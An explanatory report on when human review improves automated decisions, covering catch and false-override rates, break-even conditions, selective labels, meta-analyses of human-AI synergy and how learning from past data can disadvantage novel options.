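# Human Review of Automated Decisions: When It Improves Them, and Whether Automated Systems Favour the Conventional

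## What human review is and how its success is measured

Banks, courts, hospitals, employers and public agencies use systems that learn from past data to score people or recommend decisions about them. Such a system may be a simple risk score or a large language model, which is a program trained on a large amount of text to produce text. Human review means a person sees the system's output on a case and can accept or change it. Researchers mainly ask whether this review makes the final decisions better or worse, and whether the systems favour conventional options, which closely resemble the cases in their past data, over novel ones, which differ markedly from those cases.

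A loan application illustrates most of the parts of human review. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* describes a consumer whose loan application failed after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave them a score of 85.96%. Suppose that a lender's software refuses everyone below 90% and passes the refusals to a loan officer. The refusal is the system's output and the officer is the reviewer. An override is a decision that departs from the output, such as approving the loan. The officer may have private information, meaning facts that the system lacks, such as a permanent job contract that the applicant signed last week. She may also accept the refusal without weighing the evidence against it (automation bias), or discount a score that is more accurate than her own judgement (algorithm aversion).

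### When the reviewer comes in, and with what power

This officer reviews only flagged cases and never sees the applications that the software approves. A lender could instead require her approval before any decision takes effect, or ask her for a second opinion on a case that a colleague has already judged. It could also have her hear appeals, which the affected person starts, or audit a sample of past decisions, when it is often too late to change them but still possible to correct the software.

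A pilot programme in the US state of Utah combines nearly all of these. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used an AI system to assess requests to renew about 190 medicines. In the first phase, a licensed physician approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). In the last phase, physicians check random samples of the renewals the system has issued. The system must pass complex or contradictory cases to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any time. When a reviewing physician wanted more information before renewing, a second physician also looked at the case, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

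Accounts of the second phase differ. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines beforehand and the next 1,000 afterwards, while Fierce Healthcare reports that they review a 10% sample in the second phase. A newer Utah pilot, for acne prescriptions, also reduces review in stages. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

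Engineers and lawyers often sort these arrangements by the person's position in the process. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a person "in the loop" as approving each decision, a person "on the loop" as monitoring and stepping in on exceptions, and a person "over the loop" as setting objectives and reviewing the results in aggregate. These labels don't cover how much power the person has. When the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), reports that an external advisory group had no power to alter how Ofqual applied the algorithm. The EDPS counts the ability to intervene as part of oversight, so by its definition the group was not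 providing oversight.

### Four possible results

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the loan officer reviews 1,000 refusals and 850 are correct because those applicants would not have repaid. Each review ends in one of four ways.

| The system's output | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong (150 cases) | Error caught: 60 | Error accepted: 90 |
| Correct (850 cases) | Correct output kept: 816 | Correct output spoiled: 34 |

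Three rates summarise the table:

- System accuracy, *a*, is the share of cases that the system alone gets right: 850 of 1,000, or 85%.
- The catch rate, *c*, is the share of the system's errors that the reviewer corrects: 60 of 150, or 40%.
- The false override rate, *f*, is the share of the system's correct outputs that the reviewer changes to wrong ones: 34 of 850, or 4%.

When there are more than two options, a reviewer can replace one wrong answer, such as a wrong dose, with another. That does not count towards *c*, which covers only corrections.

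The officer made 94 overrides and raised the number of right decisions from 850 to 876. Her override rate alone would not have shown this improvement. A colleague who also made 94 overrides, but corrected 20 errors and overturned 74 correct outputs, would have left the lender with 796 right decisions, 54 fewer than with no review.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker, in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, borrow a distinction from signal detection theory, the study of how well observers tell a signal from noise. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer tells wrong outputs from correct ones, and response bias is how ready she is to object. An officer who reversed every refusal would have a catch rate and a false override rate of 100% but no sensitivity, so a catch rate means little without the false override rate. A low catch rate is also ambiguous. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates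 monitoring from intervention, and a reviewer can fail at either. She may not notice the error, or she may notice it but lack the authority or the means to change the result. Training might help her notice errors, but it would not give her that authority or those means.

### Three baselines

The table compares the officer using the software with the software alone. It doesn't show how accurate the officer would have been without the software, and that figure can't be calculated from *a*, *c* and *f*. To measure it, the lender needs officers to judge a comparable set of applications without seeing the score. If they get 90% of those right, the lender's 87.6% is higher than the software's accuracy but lower than what its officers achieve on their own.

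Measuring the success of human review involves comparing how well the person does alone, how well the system does alone, and how well they do together. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses "augmentation" to mean that the two together do better than the person alone, and "synergy" to mean that they do better than either alone.

In an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, which Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, participants saw an AI prediction for each item and then made the final choice. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. People were much more accurate with the AI than without it, but still less accurate than the AI alone. In classifying images of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%, which is synergy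 because the combination did better than either alone.

The hotel pattern is the usual one across many experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 and reported the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is measured in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). The same team later repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and read 420 papers. The corresponding differences were 0.53 and −0.35.

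The second figure in that newer pair is based on much less evidence, because only 171 of the 1,955 effects came from experiments that also measured the AI alone. Those experiments may differ from the rest in other ways. For more than nine in ten of the effects, nobody can tell whether the person improved on the AI's results alone.

Not everyone regards this as a gap. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that the relevant question for clinical practice is whether physicians with AI outperform physicians alone, partly because regulation requires human oversight anyway. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that this test is easy to pass when the AI is more accurate than the person, because the person need only follow it every time. It is then unclear why the person is there, ethical and legal reasons aside. Which test matters depends on the realistic alternative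 to using people and AI together. A hospital that is not allowed to let software act alone learns something useful by comparing its doctors with and without it. A lender deciding whether to keep its officers in the process needs to know what they add to the software, which that comparison does not show.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Everything so far assumes that someone can tell which decisions were right. The fact that determines this is called the ground truth. For a loan, it is whether the applicant would repay, which the lender learns only if it makes the loan.

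In the example of the 1,000 refusals, the lender can see that 60 of the 94 applicants whose refusals the officer overrode repaid their loans and 34 did not. It cannot see whether the other 906 would have repaid, because they never received loans. It therefore cannot tell that 816 of those refusals were correct and 90 were mistaken, and cannot calculate *a*, *c* or *f*.

Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which outcomes are known only for cases that an earlier decision let through. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering it as a graduate student advising a microlending company. When a loan officer had approved a loan that the AI would have refused, the company could use repayment records to check which decision was right, but it had no such records for loans the officer had refused and the AI would have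 approved. Employers have the same problem with candidates they reject, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) finds it wherever earlier decisions screen people in or out.

The gap also affects what a system learns. A tool that predicts whether a defendant will commit a crime on release can learn only from defendants whom judges released. In the notation of *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), developers want P(*Y* | *X*), the probability of outcome *Y* for a person with recorded characteristics *X*. Their data instead give P(*Y* | *X*, *D* = 1), the same probability among people about whom a human had already made the favourable decision *D*. Filling in the missing outcomes from released defendants with similar records can be misleading, because the judge may have acted on something that no one recorded, and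 defendants with identical files may still differ. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also stresses the problem of unrecorded information.

A randomised trial avoids part of this problem. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, studied bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge either releases the arrested person on a signature or demands a cash deposit. In a random selection of hearings, the judge received a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a score that uses age and criminal history. The judge departed from the recommendation in 232 of these 948 cases, about 24%. In the other 943 cases, the judge did not see the recommendation but still differed from it only 30% of the time, so most of the agreement was not due to the tool.

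Randomisation also makes it possible to compare accuracy. In an invented lending example, 2,000 applicants are randomly split into two groups of 1,000. Officers without the score lend to 600 people in the first group, of whom 540 repay and 60 default. Officers with the score lend to 620 people in the second group, of whom 570 repay and 50 default. The number of applicants in each group who would repay a loan is unknown, but it should be about the same in both because the split was random. Officers with the score lend to 30 more of these reliable applicants, so they wrongly refuse about 30 fewer. They also make 10 fewer bad loans. The score therefore prevents about 40 errors per 1,000 applicants, although the total number of errors in each group remains unknown. When Ben-Michael and colleagues made the equivalent comparison for bail decisions, the judge's error rate was about the same with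 the tool as without it.

Such a trial gives only a range for how well the system would have done alone, because the system decided no cases. D'Amour shows that the range is wider the more often the person was strict where the system would have been lenient, because either could have been right in those cases. In Dane County, the judge working without the tool demanded cash in 89 of 943 cases where the tool would have recommended release on a signature. If being too strict and being too lenient count equally as errors, the range is about 19 percentage points wide. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow it by using both halves of the trial together.

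### When there is no correct answer

Some decisions have no later outcome that shows whether they were right. Whether a doctor should renew a prescription before seeing new laboratory results is partly a matter of judgement, so the Utah pilot measures how often physicians agree with the system. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that over the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The system sent the other 28% of cases to a physician, who found the caution excessive in 31% of them.

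Fierce Healthcare also gives a higher figure: in 97% of cases, at least one of two physicians thought the renewal appropriate. The second physician reviewed only the cases the first had objected to, so the figure could only rise from 91%. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical licensing board, gives a fairer comparison, reporting that clinicians agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. Even this agreement does not show that the system was correct, because physicians may share a mistaken habit, and a physician who can see the system's recommendation is not giving an independent opinion.

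Reviewers can at least grade how much a disagreement matters. Doctronic rated its disputed cases on a published scale of medical risk, and none was rated above "minor-to-moderate", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. An outside auditor could also check whether the reviewer examined the relevant facts, gave reasons that fit the case, and would reach the same decision on the same file a month later. These checks can identify reviewers who are hard to trust, but they can't establish that a decision was right.

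### Aims other than accuracy

Review may serve purposes that error rates don't measure, such as giving the person affected an explanation and a hearing. Langenbucher and Bauer, in *The European Court of Justice strengthens consumer rights in credit scoring*, describe an Austrian mobile phone customer who could not extend her contract because her automated credit score was too low for a charge of €10 a month. The EU's highest court held in February 2025 that she was entitled to learn how the decision was made, according to Agence Europe's *A clear explanation must accompany any decision*. The German court in the SCHUFA case likewise found that the agency owed the consumer an account of the specific factors behind the 85.96% score. Both rights apply even if the score is correct. An appeals officer who upheld every refusal would have a catch rate of zero, but might still treat applicants with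 more dignity by listening to them and explaining the decision than by sending a form letter.

Another purpose is accountability, which requires an identifiable person who understood the decision, could have changed it, and can answer for it. Adding a reviewer can weaken accountability, because a reviewer with little time or authority is easy to blame. The EDPS warns organisations against adding a person to deflect responsibility for what the system does. In Utah, a physician approves each renewal in the first phase, but the health law scholar Michelle Mello, whom TechTarget cites, finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if a prescribing error injures a patient.

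## When a second judgement adds accuracy

Whether a reviewer raises or lowers accuracy depends on the system's accuracy *a*, her catch rate *c* and her false override rate *f*.

### The break-even condition

After review, a decision can be right because the system was correct and the reviewer left it alone, which happens in *a*(1 − *f*) of all cases. It can also be right because the system was wrong and she corrected it, which happens in (1 − *a*)*c* of them. Adding the two gives

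final accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Review helps if this total is higher than *a*. That requires the corrected errors, (1 − *a*)*c*, to outnumber the spoiled outputs, *a* × *f*. Rearranged, the condition is

*c*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

The right-hand side is the odds that the system's output is correct. Those odds rise steeply as the system's accuracy approaches 100%, so a reviewer who helps a mediocre system can harm a good one. Suppose she catches 40% of errors and spoils 5% of correct outputs, so *c*/*f* is 8.

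| System accuracy | Errors caught per 10,000 cases | Correct outputs spoiled | Final accuracy | *c*/*f* needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1,200 | 350 | 0.785 | above 2.3 |
| 0.90 | 400 | 450 | 0.895 | above 9 |
| 0.99 | 40 | 495 | 0.9445 | above 99 |

Her skill is the same in every row. She breaks even when the system is right about 89% of the time (eight times out of nine). Above that, the system makes so few errors that she introduces more than she catches. To improve on a system that is 99% accurate, she must catch errors at more than 99 times the rate at which she spoils correct outputs. If she spoiled 1% of the correct outputs, she would have to catch more than 99% of the errors.

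In a yes-or-no decision, every override either corrects an error or replaces a correct output with a wrong one, so to meet the condition, more than half of the overrides must be right. The loan officer who made 94 overrides met it, because 60 of them were right.

The condition does not include the reviewer's own accuracy. A reviewer who is less accurate than the system on her own can still improve its decisions if she steps in mainly where it is wrong. A loan officer might do this by overriding the system only when she has seen an applicant's new job contract. *Keeping an Eye on AI* treats synergy as a more demanding aim than error detection because synergy also requires the reviewer to trust the system when it is working well.

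The table holds *c* and *f* fixed while the system improves, but in practice they may change. A better system may make subtler errors, which are harder to catch, or odd ones, which are easier.

### When errors have different costs

The condition so far counts every wrong decision equally. Let *E* be the cost of leaving one of the system's errors in place, *S* the cost of spoiling a correct output, and *R* the cost of reviewing a case. Review is then worthwhile if

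(1 − *a*) × *c* × *E* > *a* × *f* × *S* + *R*

If reviewing costs nothing, this becomes *c*/*f* > [*a*/(1 − *a*)] × (*S*/*E*).

Because some errors cost more than others, a reviewer can raise accuracy and still lose money, or lower accuracy and save money. The loan officer raised the share of right decisions from 85% to 87.6%. But suppose the lender earns $500 on each loan that is repaid and loses $2,000 on each default. Her 60 good overrides would have earned $30,000 and her 34 bad ones would have lost $68,000, leaving the lender $38,000 worse off, before counting her salary.

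Suppose that a doctor rechecks head scans that software has cleared, and that 99% of these patients have no bleeding. If missing a bleed is 1,000 times as bad as ordering an unnecessary test, the required ratio drops from 99 to about 0.1. A doctor with a ratio of 8 is then worth having, even though she lowers the share of correct decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about radiology and bail, where it may be sensible to keep a person who prevents rare but very serious errors even if the AI is more accurate on average.

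Catching each error also takes more time as the system improves. A reviewer who catches 40% of the system's errors has to look at about 8 cases for each one she catches when the system is 70% accurate, and 250 when it is 99% accurate. At five minutes a case, the time per caught error rises from about 42 minutes to nearly 21 hours.

### Sensitivity and threshold

A reviewer's catch rate depends on both her sensitivity, meaning how well she can tell wrong outputs from correct ones, and her readiness to object. Langer and colleagues use signal detection theory to separate the two. In the standard version of the theory, each output gives her some impression of how suspicious it is. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but the two groups form overlapping bell curves. She overrides every output that looks more suspicious than some threshold.

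Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the usual formula to people who check AI-assisted work. In the notation used here it is

*d*′ = *z*(*c*) − *z*(*f*)

where *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve. For the reviewer with *c* = 0.40 and *f* = 0.05, *d*′ is −0.25 − (−1.64), or about 1.39. If she lowers her threshold, both rates go up and *d*′ stays the same.

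The theory also gives the best threshold. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the reviewer should override only when her impression of the output is at least *a*/(1 − *a*) times as likely for a wrong output as for a correct one. For a system that is 90% accurate, this ratio is nine. If one kind of error is worse than the other, the ratio shifts just as the break-even condition did. The table below shows what the same reviewer (*d*′ = 1.39) could achieve with the best threshold for each system.

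| System accuracy | Final accuracy with *c* = 0.40, *f* = 0.05 | Best catch rate | Best false override rate | Final accuracy at best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.785 | 53% | 9.6% | 0.793 |
| 0.90 | 0.895 | 19% | 1.1% | 0.909 |
| 0.99 | 0.9445 | 0.5% | 0.003% | 0.990 |

With the 90% system, then, she lowered accuracy only because she objected too readily. If she overrode it less often, she would catch half as many errors but still improve accuracy overall. A low catch rate may therefore reflect a sensible threshold rather than automation bias. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* defines over-reliance as a threshold that lets too many errors through, given the harm they do.

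With the 99% system, moving the threshold stops her from making decisions worse, but the gain is only about one case in 70,000. She would need much better sensitivity to be useful. At a *d*′ of 3, the best threshold would let her catch about half of the errors, reducing wrong decisions from 100 to about 63 in every 10,000. To reach that sensitivity, she would need something like private information or more time with each case.

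A reviewer may also need one threshold for cases that the system flags and another for cases that it passes. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) reaches this conclusion by modelling a person who works with a system that sorts cases into two classes. For example, fraud-detection software might check 10,000 insurance claims, flagging 200, of which 80 are fraudulent, and passing 9,800, of which 20 are fraudulent. The software is 98.6% accurate overall, but reviewing its flags would still improve the results. A reviewer who corrects 40% of its errors and overturns 5% of its correct decisions would correct 48 of the flags and spoil 4. Among the claims that the software passed, she would catch 8 frauds but wrongly reject 489 honest claims. If she can't adjust her threshold, she should check only the flags.

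Langer and colleagues apply this analysis to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. For unfair outputs, someone must first choose a standard of fairness, because without one nobody can tell which objections were right.

### Why confidence is not enough

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no rule for combining a person's and a system's answers based on how sure each one is can be safe, even under generous assumptions. Such rules include averaging the two answers and following whichever is more confident.

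The theorem concerns yes-or-no questions, with all errors counted equally. Two or more judges each give a probability of "yes", and a fixed rule turns these probabilities into a decision. Each judge is calibrated, so that, for example, 70% of the cases to which a judge gives a 70% chance turn out to be "yes". If a rule is guaranteed never to be less accurate than the *least* accurate judge, it must in effect always follow the same judge. Any rule that really combines the judges will do worse than all of them in some situations.

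This example uses the same construction as the proof. For each of 34 loan applicants, an officer and a piece of software both estimate the chance of repayment.

| Applicants | Officer's estimate | Software's estimate | Did they repay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 80% | 100% | all |
| 3 | 80% | 40% | none |
| 2 | 100% | 40% | all |
| 12 | 100% | 80% | all |
| 3 | 40% | 80% | none |
| 2 | 40% | 100% | all |

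Both are calibrated. For example, the officer gives 15 people an 80% chance of repaying, and 12 of them do. If each approves everyone with a chance above 50%, each judges 29 of the 34 people correctly. Averaging their estimates gets only 28 right, because it approves all six people who default. Following the more confident of the two gets the same 28 right.

The problem arises in the rows where one judge estimates 80% and the other 40%. The officer's 80% is accurate across all 15 people who receive it, but none of the three among them whom the software rates at 40% repays. Calibration describes each judge separately, while a good combination depends on who tends to be right when they disagree. To prove the general result, Peng and colleagues find, for each judge, a set of estimates at which the rule goes against that judge. They build a small population around each set in which going against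 the judge is a mistake, then merge these populations into one where the rule does worse than every judge.

The theorem allows one kind of collaboration, in which one judge normally decides and another steps in only when certain. Suppose the officer decides, but the software overrules her whenever it gives 100%. Together they get 31 of the 34 right, more than either does alone. The overruling judge must be completely certain, because even a 95% estimate can be badly wrong for the cases in which the judges disagree. This suggests that human reviewers should correct only obvious mistakes, although a person who feels certain may be wrong more often than a calibrated judge would be.

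The result is about guarantees, so it does not show that combining judgements usually fails. Peng and colleagues point out that majority votes work well when the voters' errors are independent, and that algorithms can learn whom to trust from records of each judge's past predictions and the outcomes. Neither condition necessarily holds when an organisation just shows a person the system's probability. The theorem also applies only when accuracy is measured by the number of wrong decisions. Under squared error, averaging is never worse than the worst judge. The case of more than two options remains open. A real reviewer can also read the file, which gives her more information than the two probabilities.

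### What experiments on older systems found

The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues is the broadest test of how this works with real people. Its 370 effects come from experiments that appeared by June 2023, mostly with AI that classified or predicted things, so it is evidence about older systems. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations it covers, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output, which is close to what this report means by human review.

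The average synergy was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). When people were better than the AI on their own, the combination outperformed both, with a synergy of +0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, with a synergy of −0.54.

In both Cabrera and colleagues' hotel-review task and their bird task, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, so human review could add accuracy only if *c*/*f* exceeded 73/27, or about 2.7. People with the AI reached 69% on the hotel reviews, so their *c*/*f* must have been lower than that. On the birds they reached 90%, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors in every 100 images, a catch rate of at least 63%. Their false override rate can't have been above 14%.

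The participants' own ability helps to explain the difference. Suppose a person ignores the AI and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. On the hotel reviews, where people alone were right 55% of the time, she would correct 55% of the AI's errors and spoil 45% of its correct outputs, a ratio of 1.2. On the birds, where people alone were right 81% of the time, her ratio would be 81/19, or 4.3, which is above the threshold of 2.7 even though she made no use of the AI.

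The hotel result could have been better, however. If the person's mistakes and the AI's were unrelated, at least one of them would have been right on about 88% of the hotel reviews. Participants could have come close to that figure if they had known which to believe, but they reached 69%. For the birds, the corresponding figure was about 95%, and participants reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task overall are also better at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. This fits both results but remains a hypothesis.

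Neither explaining the AI's output nor showing its confidence made a significant difference to synergy. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examines all 74 papers in the meta-analysis and offers a possible reason. The typical study gave people about 30 cases in one session with no practice, and only 10 of the 74 papers included feedback on the right answers. Participants in the others had little chance to learn when the AI was wrong, which is the kind of knowledge that the no free lunch theorem shows to be missing.

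When people received explanations without feedback, synergy was clearly negative, at −0.31. When they received both explanations and feedback, it was +0.30, but that estimate uses only 24 effects and its interval includes zero. As Berger and colleagues acknowledge, none of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so the studies that provided it may have differed in other ways. Their finding is a good reason to run a randomised experiment, but it is not yet strong enough to tell hospitals or banks that feedback will solve the problem.

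There are other reasons not to apply the average of −0.23 to any particular workplace. By the meta-analysis's estimate, about 98% of the variation in the synergy results reflects real differences between the experiments rather than sampling error. The participants included doctors, students and people recruited online for small payments, and some experiments measured accuracy on as few as 15 images. Synergy also varied by type of task, from −0.27 when people chose among fixed options to +0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image, although the positive figure comes from only 34 effects and could be zero. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappears when the analysis includes only the studies from 2022 and 2023.

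Perhaps the most important gap is that in nearly all of the experiments, the person and the AI both judged the whole case. Only three experiments divided the work between the person and the AI in advance. Their four effects averaged +0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so they provide almost no evidence about whether dividing the work helps.

### Whether later reviews agree

The same team's *AutoAnalysis*, which covers generative AI, found the same broad pattern in an almost entirely different set of studies. Its estimate of synergy, −0.35, is lower than the earlier −0.23, but the two confidence intervals overlap widely, so the difference does not show that review has become more harmful. Excluding the eight most unusual of the 54 experiments behind the newer estimate raises it to −0.20.

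In the newer analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found higher synergy where the person and the AI did separate parts of the task, and larger gains over people alone where the AI gave explanations. The earlier analysis had found no significant effect for either. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the new associations as leads for future experiments because they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and because studies that share one feature often share others.

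Medical research supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. According to Qian's *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (2026), a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies by Liu and colleagues found that AI generally helped clinicians, but that the two together outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Clinicians also did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) puts the review's conclusion more bluntly, reporting that the teams did not outperform the AI alone.

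The medical evidence on language models is thin. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten eligible studies, of which only two measured diagnostic accuracy. Clinicians with a model were right 1.59 times as often as clinicians alone, but the confidence interval, 0.08 to 32.74, is too wide to show whether the model helped or harmed. In the studies that also tested the model alone, adding a clinician did not always improve on the model's performance. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, reports that most found benefits from people and AI working together, but the studies defined those benefits inconsistently and mostly measured task performance rather than patient outcomes.

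Some physicians and investors draw a stronger conclusion. Medical Economics reports that Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in an August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA* that once AI is consistently better than doctors, having doctors correct its errors will probably make care worse. One of the co-authors runs a health AI company, and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI.

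Their prediction fits the −0.54 in the 2024 meta-analysis, but it does not follow from the AI's superiority alone. The essay cites a test in which OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of difficult cases, while physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of those cases. That leaves 40% of the model's diagnoses to correct. If reviewing physicians fixed 10% of these errors, they would improve the results as long as they spoiled fewer than 6.7% of the correct diagnoses. Whether they would do so depends on *c* and *f*, which a comparison of doctors alone with AI alone cannot measure.

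The clearest exception to the general pattern comes from a study in which people could converse with the AI. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two older language models. People alone were right 55.5% of the time and GPT-4o alone 71%. People working with GPT-4o did better than either. Llama-3.1-8B scored only 39% alone, but it still raised people's accuracy by about 16 percentage points. People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so they did more than copy its answers.

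These people questioned the AI as they worked, rather than approving or rejecting a finished output. For comparison, Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to an earlier experiment in which 1,621 people judged the tone of texts or solved logic problems. Some worked alone, while others saw the AI's answer and an explanation but could not ask it anything. The gains came almost entirely from people following the AI when it was right. On every item that the AI got wrong, people who saw its advice did worse than people who worked alone.

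## How learning from past data can favour conventional options

A system can be accurate on familiar kinds of cases and still underrate novel ones. If novel cases are rare, these errors barely lower its overall accuracy, so a reviewer who knows only that figure would not know where to look for them. Several features of learning from past data can lead a system to underrate novel cases, each under particular conditions.

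### Few examples

Suppose that an investor's software sorts startups by type of business and estimates each type's chance of success from past investments, 8% of which succeeded overall. A type with only four past investments can have a raw success rate of 0%, 25% or more, but nothing in between, which is too erratic to rely on. Statisticians therefore use shrinkage, which pulls each estimate towards the overall average and pulls harder when there are fewer examples. A common formula is

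score = (successes + *kμ*)/(*n* + *k*)

where *n* is the number of past investments of that type, *μ* is the overall success rate, and *k* sets the strength of the pull. With *k* = 20 and *μ* = 8%, the formula in effect adds 20 imaginary investments with an average success rate to each type's record.

A familiar type with 24 successes in 200 investments scores 11.6%, close to its raw rate of 12%. Suppose a novel type has a true success rate of 15%, but nobody knows this. The investor's partners back four such startups on a hunch. There is a 52% chance (0.85 to the fourth power) that all four fail, in which case the type scores 6.7%. If the investor backs only types that score at least 10%, it will then reject the novel type and keep backing the familiar one, even though the novel type has the higher true success rate.

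One success in the first four would raise the score to 10.8%, but three more failures would then lower it to 9.6%. If the software updated its scores after each further investment, it would have rejected about three-quarters of novel types with this true rate by the seventh investment.

Without the partners' hunch, the type would not have had even four chances, because an untested type scores 8%, the overall average, which is below the cut-off. Ordinary software treats untested types the same way. scikit-learn-contrib's *Target Encoder*, a free tool that turns categories into numbers, by default gives the overall average to any category missing from its data. The similar tool in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, can estimate from the data how strongly to pull scores towards the overall average.

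Shrinkage can also help novel options. Without it, the type with four failures would have scored 0%. An untested type is rejected only when the average is below the cut-off, as it usually is when an organisation picks a few candidates from many. A lender that accepts anyone with more than a 90% chance of repaying, and whose average applicant has a 95% chance, would accept a type of applicant it had never seen before.

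### Rejected options leave no record

Once the investor stops backing the novel type, its record stays at four failures. Because of this selective labels problem, the software can correct a score that is too high but not one that is too low. The investor keeps backing an overrated type until its failures bring the score down, but an underrated type gets no backing, so no new results arrive to raise its score. Denrell and March (2001) called this asymmetry the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* and argued that it biases learning against both risky and novel alternatives.

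The bias appears even when a poor start only reduces the number of later trials. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives the example of a learner who twice tries an option whose payoffs vary around a true average of zero. If the first two payoffs average above zero, the learner tries it ten more times, and otherwise only once more. The learner's final average is below zero about 59% of the time. If the later payoffs average zero, a first average of +1 falls to about 0.17 after ten more trials, while a first average of −1 rises only to about −0.67 after one more.

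A learner who properly allows for small samples avoids part of this problem. Denrell proves that such a learner's beliefs are correct on average across many options. Under his assumptions, though, most such learners still end up with an estimate that is too low, and a minority with high estimates offsets them in the average.

Retraining on new data does not help if the new data come only from accepted cases. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, construct an extreme example in which every loan applicant would repay. The lender's first model accepts only the smaller of two groups, which makes up 10% of applicants. All of those borrowers repay, so retraining makes the model favour their group as strongly as its settings allow. The lender never learns that the other 90% would also have repaid. Retraining the same model on everyone's outcomes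 would have led it to accept both groups.

Statistical corrections often give more weight to the accepted cases that most resemble the rejected ones. This is impossible if nobody ever accepted a similar case. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail in this situation, even when the records contain every relevant fact.

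The gap in outcome data is smaller where past decision-makers disagreed. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that a lenient loan officer approves some applicants whom a strict colleague would refuse, so the lender sees outcomes for borderline cases. Replacing the officers with one system and one cut-off would remove this information. Disagreement between officers also provides no outcomes for options that all of them refused.

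### Adding a bonus for uncertainty

The investor could close the gap by trying some uncertain options. One method, the upper confidence bound, ranks options by an optimistic estimate, which is the best estimate plus a bonus that shrinks as the system gets more data on the option. In the table below, the bonus is one standard deviation of the uncertainty around each score, calculated from the same assumptions as the shrinkage formula.

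| Type of startup | Score | Bonus | Score with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, 24 successes in 200 | 11.6% | 2.2 points | 13.8% |
| Novel, never tried | 8.0% | 5.9 points | 13.9% |
| Novel, 4 failures in 4 | 6.7% | 5.0 points | 11.7% |
| Novel, 9 failures in 9 | 5.5% | 4.2 points | 9.7% |

With the same 10% cut-off, the investor now tries the untested type without relying on a hunch, and gives up only after nine failures in a row. The chance of dropping the 15% type before it has a single success falls from 52% to 23%. Many versions of the method also let the bonus grow slowly while an option goes untried, so no option is excluded permanently.

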